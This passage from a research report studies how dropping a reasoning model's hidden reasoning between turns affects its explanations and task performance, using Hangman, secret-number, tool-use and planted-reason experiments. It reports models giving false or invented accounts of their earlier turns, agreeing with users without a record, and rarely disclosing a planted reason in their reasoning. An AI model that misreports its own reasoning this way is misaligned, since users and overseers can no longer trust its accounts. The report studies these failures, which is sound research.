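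Moving a conversation to another account can also make its earlier reasoning unusable. Reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. Anthropic says this restriction also protects private information in transcripts that people share or leak. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI removes reasoning if the developer's identifier for the end user changes, or if only one of the two requests includes an identifier. A developer who starts sending identifiers mid-conversation would therefore lose the earlier reasoning, even though the user is the same.

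#### Compaction

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so compaction replaces the older turns with a summary. This can remove more than the deletion operator, because the exact questions, answers and tool results are lost along with the reasoning. Anthropic's version can keep the most recent turns word for word. If a developer's program does the summarising instead, it changes the text before those recent turns, so the reasoning in those turns can also fail the preserved-thinking check.

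A summary can also preserve the reason for an answer. If the summary of the multiplication example includes "calculated 48 × 25 by rounding to 50", the model can answer the follow-up question correctly without its original reasoning. If the summary instead records "multiplied by 100 and divided by 4", the model will probably repeat that. Its explanation would be false but not confabulated, because the model would be relying on an incorrect record.

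## How a missing record can lead to an invented account

The hypothesis that dropped reasoning leads to invented explanations depends on two further claims. The first is that, without the reasoning, the model lacks information it needs to explain its earlier answer. This follows from probability theory whenever several methods could have produced the same answer. The second is that the model responds by making something up. Whether it does depends largely on its training.

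### What the model can work out from the visible text

Suppose a user asks "Is 221 a prime number? Just yes or no." The model reasons out of sight and replies "No". The user then asks "How did you work that out?" Five symbols describe this exchange:

- *q* is the original question.
- *r* is the hidden reasoning behind the answer.
- *a* is the visible answer.
- *u* is the follow-up question.
- *e* is the explanation the model gives.

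A language model gives each possible reply a probability and picks among them partly at random. With retained reasoning, it draws its explanation from

*p*(*e* | *q*, *r*, *a*, *u*),

where the vertical bar means "given". With dropped reasoning, it draws from

*p*(*e* | *q*, *a*, *u*).

Suppose the model could have reached "No" in three ways. It might have divided 221 by small primes in turn until 13 went in exactly. It might have noticed that 221 is 15² − 2², which equals (15 − 2) × (15 + 2). Or it might have remembered that 13 × 17 is 221. With dropped reasoning, the method the model used doesn't affect how likely it is to give each explanation, as with the two routes to 1,200.

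Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Applied here, it gives

*I*(*r*; *e*) ≤ *I*(*r*; *q*, *a*, *u*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The explanation can't reveal more about the hidden reasoning than the visible text does, because the model produces it from the visible text and chance alone. Thinking for longer doesn't help. The model may write pages of new reasoning before it explains itself, but those pages come from the same visible text. The inequality does assume that only text carries over between turns, and no trace of the old reasoning in the model's internal activations.

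How much the visible text reveals depends on the case. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each line of reasoning once the question and answer are known:

*p*(*r* | *q*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*r* | *q*) × *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how often the model reasons this way about this question, and the second is how likely that reasoning is to end in this answer. All three methods for 221 lead to "No", so that answer doesn't show which one the model used. A wrong answer can be better evidence of the method. If the model had answered "1,225" to 48 × 25, it would probably have rounded 48 up to 50 and then subtracted one 25 instead of two.

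The model can also get information from the follow-up question. A user who has read a summary of the reasoning might ask "Why did you use a difference of squares?", and the model could not otherwise have known that it used one.

### How often a reconstruction is right

Suppose that when the model answers "No" to the question about 221, the probability is 0.6 that it used repeated division, 0.3 that it used the difference of squares and 0.1 that it used memory. Always naming repeated division would then be right 60% of the time. Naming the methods at random in those proportions would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46% of the time.

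Even the 46% figure assumes that the model names each method as often as it uses it, which may not be true. Models learn to explain things largely from text that people wrote for readers, and that text may favour neat methods over the ones people actually used. If the model claimed the difference of squares 80% of the time and each of the other two methods 10% of the time, it would be right in only 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 31% of cases.

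Some questions leave much less room for error. If a user writes "Use Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. Just the number", the method and the numbers determine every step. Dividing 84 by 30 leaves 24, dividing 30 by 24 leaves 6, and 6 goes into 24 exactly, so the answer is 6. A model with no record can run the algorithm again and describe what it did the first time almost perfectly. It could still be wrong if it had skipped the algorithm and spotted the 6, much as o3-mini seems to have taken shortcuts with Halstead and Westover's factoring program.

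An arbitrary choice is at the other extreme. A user asks for a number between 1 and 100, the model replies "37", and the user asks "Why 37?" The model might have avoided round numbers, rejected 42 as too obvious, or settled on 37 without writing down any reason. If 20 such histories are equally likely, any guess has at most a 5% chance of being right. Secret-word games are harder still because the visible text doesn't contain the choice.

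The table below compares the three cases using illustrative probabilities. The last column shows how many bits of information are lost when the reasoning is dropped. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Probabilities of the possible histories | Always naming the likeliest | Naming them in proportion | Information lost |
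|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm on 84 and 30 | 0.98, 0.02 | 98% right | 96% right | 0.14 bits |
| Is 221 prime? | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% right | 46% right | 1.30 bits |
| Pick a number | 20 histories at 0.05 each | 5% right | 5% right | 4.32 bits |

A reconstruction can also be useful without being true. In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the unstated reasoning behind what people had said, including questions from US Supreme Court justices and comments by Reddit users. They distinguish reasoning, which leads to an action, from rationalization, which someone constructs once the action is known. In their example, a person in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but "I like orange juice" explains it better, because a thirsty person might just as well have asked for water.

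To find better rationalizations, the researchers had a model write four for each remark. They then gave each one to a model that could see the earlier conversation but not the remark, and kept the rationalization that led to the closest match with the actual remark. Adding the selected rationalizations to examples of a person's past remarks helped models imitate that person. With one of the models, these imitations beat those based on unselected rationalizations in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. But Zhu and colleagues caution that a selected rationalization may not be the person's true reasoning.

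In the 221 example, each of the three methods would let another model predict "No", so all three would pass the test. The test measures *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*), how well the reasoning leads to the answer, but whether a report is true depends on which reasoning took place.

### Why a model might guess

Training may discourage a model from admitting that it can't see its earlier reasoning. Developers commonly have people compare replies, train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns this preference, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

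Explanations of earlier answers are especially prone to this problem because a rater who can't see the hidden reasoning can't tell a true account from a false one. If the rater gives 1 point to any plausible account and 0 to an admission of not knowing, a plausible guess always scores higher, even for "Why 37?", where the guess is wrong at least 95% of the time.

The result changes if raters can compare the account with the saved reasoning. Say a true account scores 1, a false one scores −*c* and an admission scores 0. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

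*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*c*) = *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Admitting the gap is better when this is below zero, which happens when

*c* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

For the question about 221, the best guess has *p* = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3. The threshold is 49 for Euclid's algorithm and about 0.05 for the arbitrary number. With a penalty of 3, a model would therefore score best on average by explaining the divisor, where it is almost certainly right, and admitting that it can't account for 37.

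Checking every account would be expensive, and occasional checks require a much larger penalty. Suppose raters check one account in ten and give the rest 1 point for plausibility. At *p* = 0.6, the expected score of a guess becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4*c*),

which stays positive until *c* reaches 24. A developer who set the penalty at 3 would still be training the model to guess.

Research on factual questions supports the general point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same confidence threshold and derives the penalty that matches it. If a model should answer only when it is more than a fraction *t* sure, the penalty for an error should be *t* / (1 − *t*).

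Most popular tests set no penalty for wrong answers. In an earlier version of this work, OpenAI found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave it partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is.

Judging models on accuracy alone can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

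Kalai and colleagues also gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how each response would be scored, varying the reward for declining. The models declined more often when the reward was higher, which suggests that they can adjust. But they still guessed so often that, when the scoring was equivalent to an error penalty of 3 or 9, all four did worse than a model that never answered.

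These experiments tested factual knowledge, so they show how models treat uncertainty in general rather than how they explain their own earlier turns. One of the paper's theoretical results suggests a connection. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. What a model wrote in a private conversation will normally not have appeared in its training text, so the model is even less likely to have learned why it chose 37 than to have learned an obscure person's birthday.

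### Doubling down

An invented account can also affect the answers that come after it. Suppose the model found that 221 was not prime by repeated division, but told the user that it had noticed a difference of squares. The user asks "Are you sure that's how you did it?" With *e*₁ for the first explanation and *u*₂ for the new question, the model draws its second explanation from

*p*(*e*₂ | *q*, *a*, *u*, *e*₁, *u*₂).

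The invented account is now part of the evidence. Imagine that the model treats *e*₁ as the word of someone who remembers the calculation and who names the right method 90% of the time and each wrong method 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it used the difference of squares becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

The correct figure is still 0.3. The model produced *e*₁ without access to *r*, so *e*₁ adds no information about *r* beyond what the question and answer already gave. If the model treated its own guess as a memory, its confidence would rise from 30% to 89% with no new evidence.

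Dropped reasoning makes this mistake easier to make. While composing the first explanation, the model may have noted in its hidden reasoning that it couldn't see the original working and would offer a plausible method. If the system keeps only the current turn's reasoning, that note is also gone by the second question. Something similar could have happened when o3 added a lost clipboard to its story about a typing error, but this hasn't been established.

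*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described a related problem before reasoning models existed. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them first. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. When tested separately on their own false justifications, ChatGPT identified 67% as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

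So the models could often reject these claims but made them anyway to fit an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to continue a text consistently. The false justifications came in the same response as the answer, so dropped reasoning did not contribute to them.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found the same tendency in long factual answers from small open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely to follow another false claim as to follow a true one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The models' uncertainty about the next word rose sharply when they began a false claim but fell by half within a single token, so a model can sound sure of an invented claim almost as soon as it starts one.

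#### From one turn to the next

A model's earlier answers have a similar influence on its answers in later turns. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. In some runs the first answer stayed visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not.

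The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This suggests that the model had favored the visible answer because it was presented as the model's own. An invented explanation has the same advantage because it appears in the conversation as the model's own words.

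The study measured choices between two latitudes, so it can't show how firmly a model would defend an account of its reasoning. The model also had an opposite tendency to give too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, at least twice what the advice deserved by Kumaran and colleagues' calculation. After such advice, it switched 39.2% of the time even when its first answer was visible, and 85.0% of the time when that answer was hidden.

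A user who challenges an invented account may therefore get a retraction instead of another excuse. Suppose the user says "Surely you just divided by small primes?" and the model replies "You're right, I did." In the 221 example the user is correct, but the model has agreed without a record of what it did. It might also have agreed if the user had suggested that it recalled the answer from memory. Neither a firm defence nor an apology is good evidence of what the model did.

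Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that false statements can persist between turns in real conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies to messages from 150 logged ChatGPT conversations, with the original assistant's earlier replies still in place. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 27 of the new replies repeated a false fact from an earlier one or treated it as true. When the researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated Wikipedia text of the same length and generated those 27 replies again, none showed the problem.

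The researchers reran only replies that the judge had already flagged, so some of the improvement could be chance, but a fall from 27 to zero is hard to explain by chance alone. The false facts came from whichever models wrote the original ChatGPT replies, so GPT-5.2 was continuing other models' mistakes. In one rerun it apologised for the Wikipedia filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written none of them. It had only the visible conversation to go on, and it took responsibility for text that the researchers had inserted.

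Studies of task performance point the same way. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) considers tasks in which the user supplies the details gradually and the model commits itself too early. It expresses the harm as

*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*),

where *U* stands for the user's messages and *A* for the model's own earlier replies. On average, the model is more likely to get the task right without its earlier replies. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces between 70% and over 90% of errors in such conversations to the model's previous responses. It counts both responses that were wrong and ones that seemed correct but misled the model later. Neither result concerns explanations, but both suggest that models often fail to discount what they have already said.

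### Where the argument is incomplete

The model can still reply truthfully when information is missing, since "I can't see my earlier working" is true whichever method it used for 221. Such replies can be common under *p*(*e* | *q*, *a*, *u*). OpenAI similarly says that hallucinations in general are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

Although dropped reasoning leaves no visible gap, the model can still detect that something is missing, because its context contains "No" and no working. It doesn't need information about what the server removed.

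The incentive to please raters also applies when the model can see its reasoning. If the retained reasoning shows that the model guessed that 221 wasn't prime, claiming to have divided carefully may still earn a better rating than admitting the guess. Training on such ratings could therefore lead a model to conceal reasoning it can see, as well as to confabulate when the reasoning is missing. Dropped reasoning should make the most difference when the true method is hard to infer and not embarrassing, because a model that could see such a method would have little incentive to misreport it.

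The probability model also limits how much difference it can make. Suppose a model without its reasoning admits the gap in a fraction *d* of its replies and otherwise names the likeliest method. Its share of false accounts is then

(1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*).

For the question about 221, that is 40% if the model never admits the gap and 20% if it admits it half the time. For Euclid's algorithm, it is at most 2%. If a model regularly gave false accounts of how it found that divisor, it would be failing to use information in the visible text, so dropped reasoning would be a poor explanation.

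## Tests in which earlier reasoning or a secret choice is missing

It is hard to check whether a model tested 221 by repeated division, but easier to check its claim about a secret word. In Hangman, the host shows a blank for each letter of the word and says whether each guessed letter is in it. If the guess is A, a host who picked "galaxy" has to say yes, and one who picked "jungle" has to say no.

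Baldelli and colleagues played this game with Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to the summary of its hidden reasoning, the model chose "galaxy" and then showed six blanks. The user asked whether there was an A. In the summary for that turn, the word was "jungle", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

Both words fit six blanks, so the model could not tell from the visible conversation which one it had chosen. Baldelli and colleagues prove that no model limited to the visible conversation can guarantee consistent answers while more than one secret still fits. The proof assumes that the secret varies, because a host that always picked "planet" could stay consistent without any memory.

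### Hangman with and without the hidden reasoning

The main experiment used four open reasoning models: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. All four produced hidden reasoning before replying. The researchers deleted that reasoning after every turn in one condition and kept all of it in another. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret medical condition and answered questions about symptoms.

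After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they told the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. It also failed if it had already given the secret away in the visible conversation. Each score below comes from 50 games.

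| Game and model | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept | Short private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

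The last column shows results when a separate step updated a private note after each turn. The note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. In most cases it worked about as well, because it stated the secret outright. Qwen3 32B did badly in the diagnosis game even with its reasoning, apparently because it tended to name the condition in its visible replies.

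Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve material from the visible chat. None scored above 14% in Hangman. The systems stored the rules and the guessed letters, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the chat.

Models that kept their reasoning were also told to use it, while the others were told only to be helpful, so the instruction may explain some of the difference in scores. But it could hardly have supplied a missing word, so the reasoning must account for most of the difference. The researchers repeated the Hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B after two, four, six and eight turns. It scored 94–100% with its reasoning and 8–18% without, so the 82% in the table was probably low by chance.

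This is strong evidence that dropping the reasoning can remove information the model needs. It is much weaker evidence that a model then invents an account, because the questions allowed only a single word or a yes or no, which left no permitted way to answer "I no longer have the word". Within those limits, GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often accepted several different words in Hangman.

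### What the commercial models said when challenged

Baldelli and colleagues allowed free answers in their separate chats with commercial products. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all agreed to host Hangman without warning that they might lose the word. After one guess, the user asked each model to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere it could see, and to admit it if the word was not. All three said they had no stored word.

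GPT-5.1 had shown five blanks and ruled out the letter A. When challenged, it wrote that its claim to have a word in mind "was role-play, not an actual stored state". That may well be true, because GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning in this chat and Baldelli and colleagues believe it skipped that step. If it did, there was no earlier choice to lose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did produce hidden reasoning, but without that text nobody can tell whether it ever picked a word.

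Gemini's chat is more informative because the summaries show two different words. In its admission, Gemini also said that it had never checked the letter against one specific word, only against every word that would fit the blanks. According to the summary, it had checked the letter against "jungle". So Gemini gave a specific, plausible and apparently false explanation of an earlier turn, after seemingly losing the reasoning that would have corrected it.

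This example is the closest in the study to the behaviour Transluce described, but it is a single chat, and the summary could misstate the reasoning. The user had also suggested the answer by asking the model to admit that it didn't have a word. The same prompt helps explain why all three models were so forthcoming, so their admissions don't show how often a model would say, without being asked, that its record is missing.

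### Secret numbers and twenty questions

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with a simpler secret in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. The user asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model replied that it had. The user then asked whether the number was, for example, 7, and told the model to answer yes or no. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers.

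If a model has already picked a number, it should say yes to that number and no to the rest. Across separate conversations, the probabilities of a yes must therefore add up to 1:

*p*(yes | 1) + *p*(yes | 2) + … + *p*(yes | 10) = 1.

If a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%, it should answer yes to 7 in 60% of them and yes to 3 in 40%, so its yes rates should total 1. Seven of the 17 models tested never answered yes to any number. The total was 0.03 for o4-mini, 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.085, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. It was probably responding to how likely each guess seemed rather than to a number it had chosen.

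The researchers appear to have written the reply in which the model claims to have thought of a number. If so, the models never had a chance to pick a number in their hidden reasoning, so there was no choice to drop. The experiment shows how models answer questions about a choice that does not exist. A model faces the same situation when a developer writes its earlier replies by hand.

In a second game, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When the researchers reminded it of the chosen object at every question and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so the missing secret explains only some of the contradictions.

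Consistent answers also don't prove that a model remembers a secret choice. In the twenty-questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model loses as soon as an answer conflicts with an earlier one, but a model with no secret could win by checking each new answer against the visible conversation.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* by asking for the secret directly. Their models picked one of ten listed numbers or objects and answered another model's yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked. In nearly every game, the answer changed at least once. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, even though a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's replies to the other model.

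These questions resemble follow-up questions, since they ask about an earlier choice and get a specific answer. When two answers differ, at least one must be false. But Luo and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, which is not the same as keeping or dropping it between turns. The results were also mixed, since switching reasoning on raised DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of change from 38% to 54% with numbers but lowered it from 38% to 27% with objects.

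### What deletion does to tool use

A secret word is recorded only in the model's reasoning, but tool calls and their results usually stay in the context after the reasoning is dropped, and a model may be able to continue from those alone.

Li and colleagues tested this on eight open reasoning models, using multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. Five models attempted 794 tasks and three attempted 200, with three runs of each. They compared the three rules described earlier: keeping all the reasoning, deleting it from every earlier turn, and deleting it from the first 40% of turns. A program then checked whether each task had ended correctly, with no information about which rule applied.

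| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Deleted from all earlier turns | Deleted from first 40% | Points lost to full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | 51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 |
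| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 |

Baichuan-M2-32B went from solving half its tasks to solving almost none, while five other models barely changed. R1-Distill-14B improved, but it failed nearly every task under every rule. Model size does not explain the pattern, since Baichuan, GLM-Z1-32B and Qwen3-32B all have about 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suspect differences in training caused it, but their experiment can't confirm this.

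The amount of deleted reasoning made little difference for Qwen3-32B either. Its success rate on 200 tasks stayed between 53.0% and 56.5% whether the researchers deleted none, some or all of the earlier reasoning. The full results also correct an earlier test of GLM-Z1-32B on only 40 tasks, in which deletion had seemed to lower the model's success rate by 10 points.

Success rates don't capture every effect of removing earlier reasoning. Qwen3-8B succeeded at one task both with and without its earlier reasoning, but it made 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it. Li and colleagues call this compensation, because the model appears to work out the deleted plan again. R1-Distill-14B tended to loop. After it lost the first 40% of its reasoning, the share of its sessions that repeated an identical call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session it listed the same directory 418 times. Baichuan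 more often failed quietly, in one example stopping after a single command.

The results for Baichuan and GLM-Z1-9B are good evidence that the later turns depended on something in the deleted reasoning. The small effects on the other models do not show that those models could explain their earlier turns. Qwen3-8B might work out a new plan and finish the task with no way to check whether the new plan matches the old one. A model that stops or repeats itself has not invented an explanation.

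### When fresh reasoning makes up for the loss

Other studies have found modest benefits from keeping earlier reasoning. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also used multi-turn tasks from BFCL and found that keeping it improved the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3–5%. Li and colleagues found no benefit for Qwen3-8B. This difference may not be meaningful, because Liu and colleagues' scores varied by up to about 3% between random seeds and changed by 6–8% when the same conversation was formatted differently.

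In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated the value of old reasoning from the value of new reasoning. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes the system announced that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history of commands and announcements, which always stayed in its context.

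Let *V* be the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. The benefits of new and old reasoning are then

Δ_new = *V*(no reasoning) − *V*(new reasoning only)

Δ_old = *V*(new reasoning only) − *V*(new and old reasoning).

For Qwen3-8B in eight-turn tasks, Δ_new was 20.9 percentage points and Δ_old was 0.5, which is not clearly different from zero. Keeping old reasoning helped more in longer tasks. With sixteen turns, it cut *V* from 4.6% to 1.7% even though the agent also produced new reasoning. When the agent had to act without new reasoning, keeping the old reasoning cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions.

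Old notes can also mislead a model. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and the system then locked the file. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when it could see only its past commands and in 31 when it could also see the notes in its earlier replies. With the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none when given its own reasoning for the locked version. The written reasoning strongly influenced the action in this task, so a saved copy would contain much of the information needed to explain that action.

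The agent can work out again from the history which files are locked, so it can do its job almost perfectly without its old reasoning. It may still be unable to explain what it did, because the history does not show why it checked one file before another.

In ordinary dialogue, keeping the reasoning may lower performance slightly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation. When it kept its earlier reasoning, the model did a little worse on average at reaching social goals, giving emotional support and persuading someone to donate, but better at haggling over a price. Some of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

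The same model did best on all four when it held the conversation through tool calls and received the other person's replies as tool results. This setup also kept the reasoning. The benefit of keeping reasoning may therefore depend on whether the conversation resembles the format in which the model learned to use it.

Huang and colleagues found another case where a model did better with less of its own text. They used maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece, and performance partly recovered when they removed all the model's earlier replies. In one example, the model had carried flawed reasoning through several rounds until it concluded that the problem was impossible. Because they removed whole replies, the result does not isolate the effect of hidden reasoning.

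### Two cases from practice

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules. The benchmark's official software discarded a model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting off old history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

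OpenAI changed both settings before measuring the new score, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain. It also observed that the model thought for less time before each move once it could see its earlier reasoning. The large gain makes sense if the model works out the rules of a game mainly in its hidden reasoning. In the BFCL tasks, by contrast, the tool results may contain most of what the model needs next.

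In the other case, the reasoning was dropped by accident. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, a change on March 26, 2026 was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the task in progress could disappear.

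Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from March until April 7, so that change may have caused some of the complaints from those weeks. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which suggests that losing earlier reasoning can disrupt capable commercial models as well as small open ones.

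No published experiment seems to have deleted a model's hidden reasoning and then checked whether its explanations were true. The deletion and retention studies measure only performance. Anthropic also reports only how the quality of the work changed in the affected sessions. Users in those sessions might well have asked questions like "Why did you change that file?", and the model's answers would have been useful evidence.

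### False accounts in an agent's own notes

In a design called Reflexion, an agent writes a short explanation of each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of such an agent, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, attempting simulated household tasks.

In 16 tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of its 121 reflections on those tasks named the object it was supposed to handle. In the most extreme case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. When the researchers erased the reflections before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt. With the reflections, those two tasks had taken 7 and 8 attempts.

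Dixit and colleagues then had a program pick out the failed actions and insert them into the prompt for the next reflection. The correct object appeared in 134 of 156 reflections, though the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. With a newer model, GPT-4o mini, the correct object appeared every time without this help, so the original problem may be largely limited to older models.

The paper calls these false notes "memory confabulation", but they don't fit this report's narrower meaning of the term. The agent wrote each reflection from the record of its failed attempt, and every new attempt began with the correct task description. It had the evidence to correct its false accounts when it gave them, so missing information can't be the cause.

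## Explanations given while the reasoning is still in view

The Reflexion agent wrote false notes while the evidence was still in its context, so keeping a model's hidden reasoning may not be enough to make its explanations true. In the largest relevant experiment, Hao and colleagues planted a reason in models' hidden reasoning and then asked the models to explain their answers. The models rarely named the planted reason. The paper does not state whether they could still see it, so they may have concealed it or may have lost access to it when their reasoning was dropped from the context.

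### Planting a reason and asking about it

When asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, three models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B) normally include Einstein in more than 99% of runs. When the researchers planted a sentence in the models' reasoning that ruled Einstein out, the models continued as if they had written it themselves and usually left him off the list. In the next turn, the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

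They used 50 requests of this kind, on subjects such as novels and drinks companies, and each had one item that the models almost always listed. Every item had an extreme reason, which was always hatred of humans, and a plausible one. The plausible reasons were milder complaints, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name or that Coca-Cola's marketing had links to unhealthy sugar consumption. With 100 runs for each combination, there were 50 × 2 × 100 × 3 = 30,000 follow-up answers.

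The disclosure rate is the share of follow-up answers that name the reason known to have shaped the earlier answer. A judge model, GPT-OSS 20B, sorted the answers into disclosures, specific false explanations and evasions. Three people also labelled 500 of the answers, and the judge's label matched their majority label on 93.6% of them.

| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the item | Disclosure rate | Range across requests |
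|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 0–29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 1–91% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 0–48% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 16–99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0–24% |
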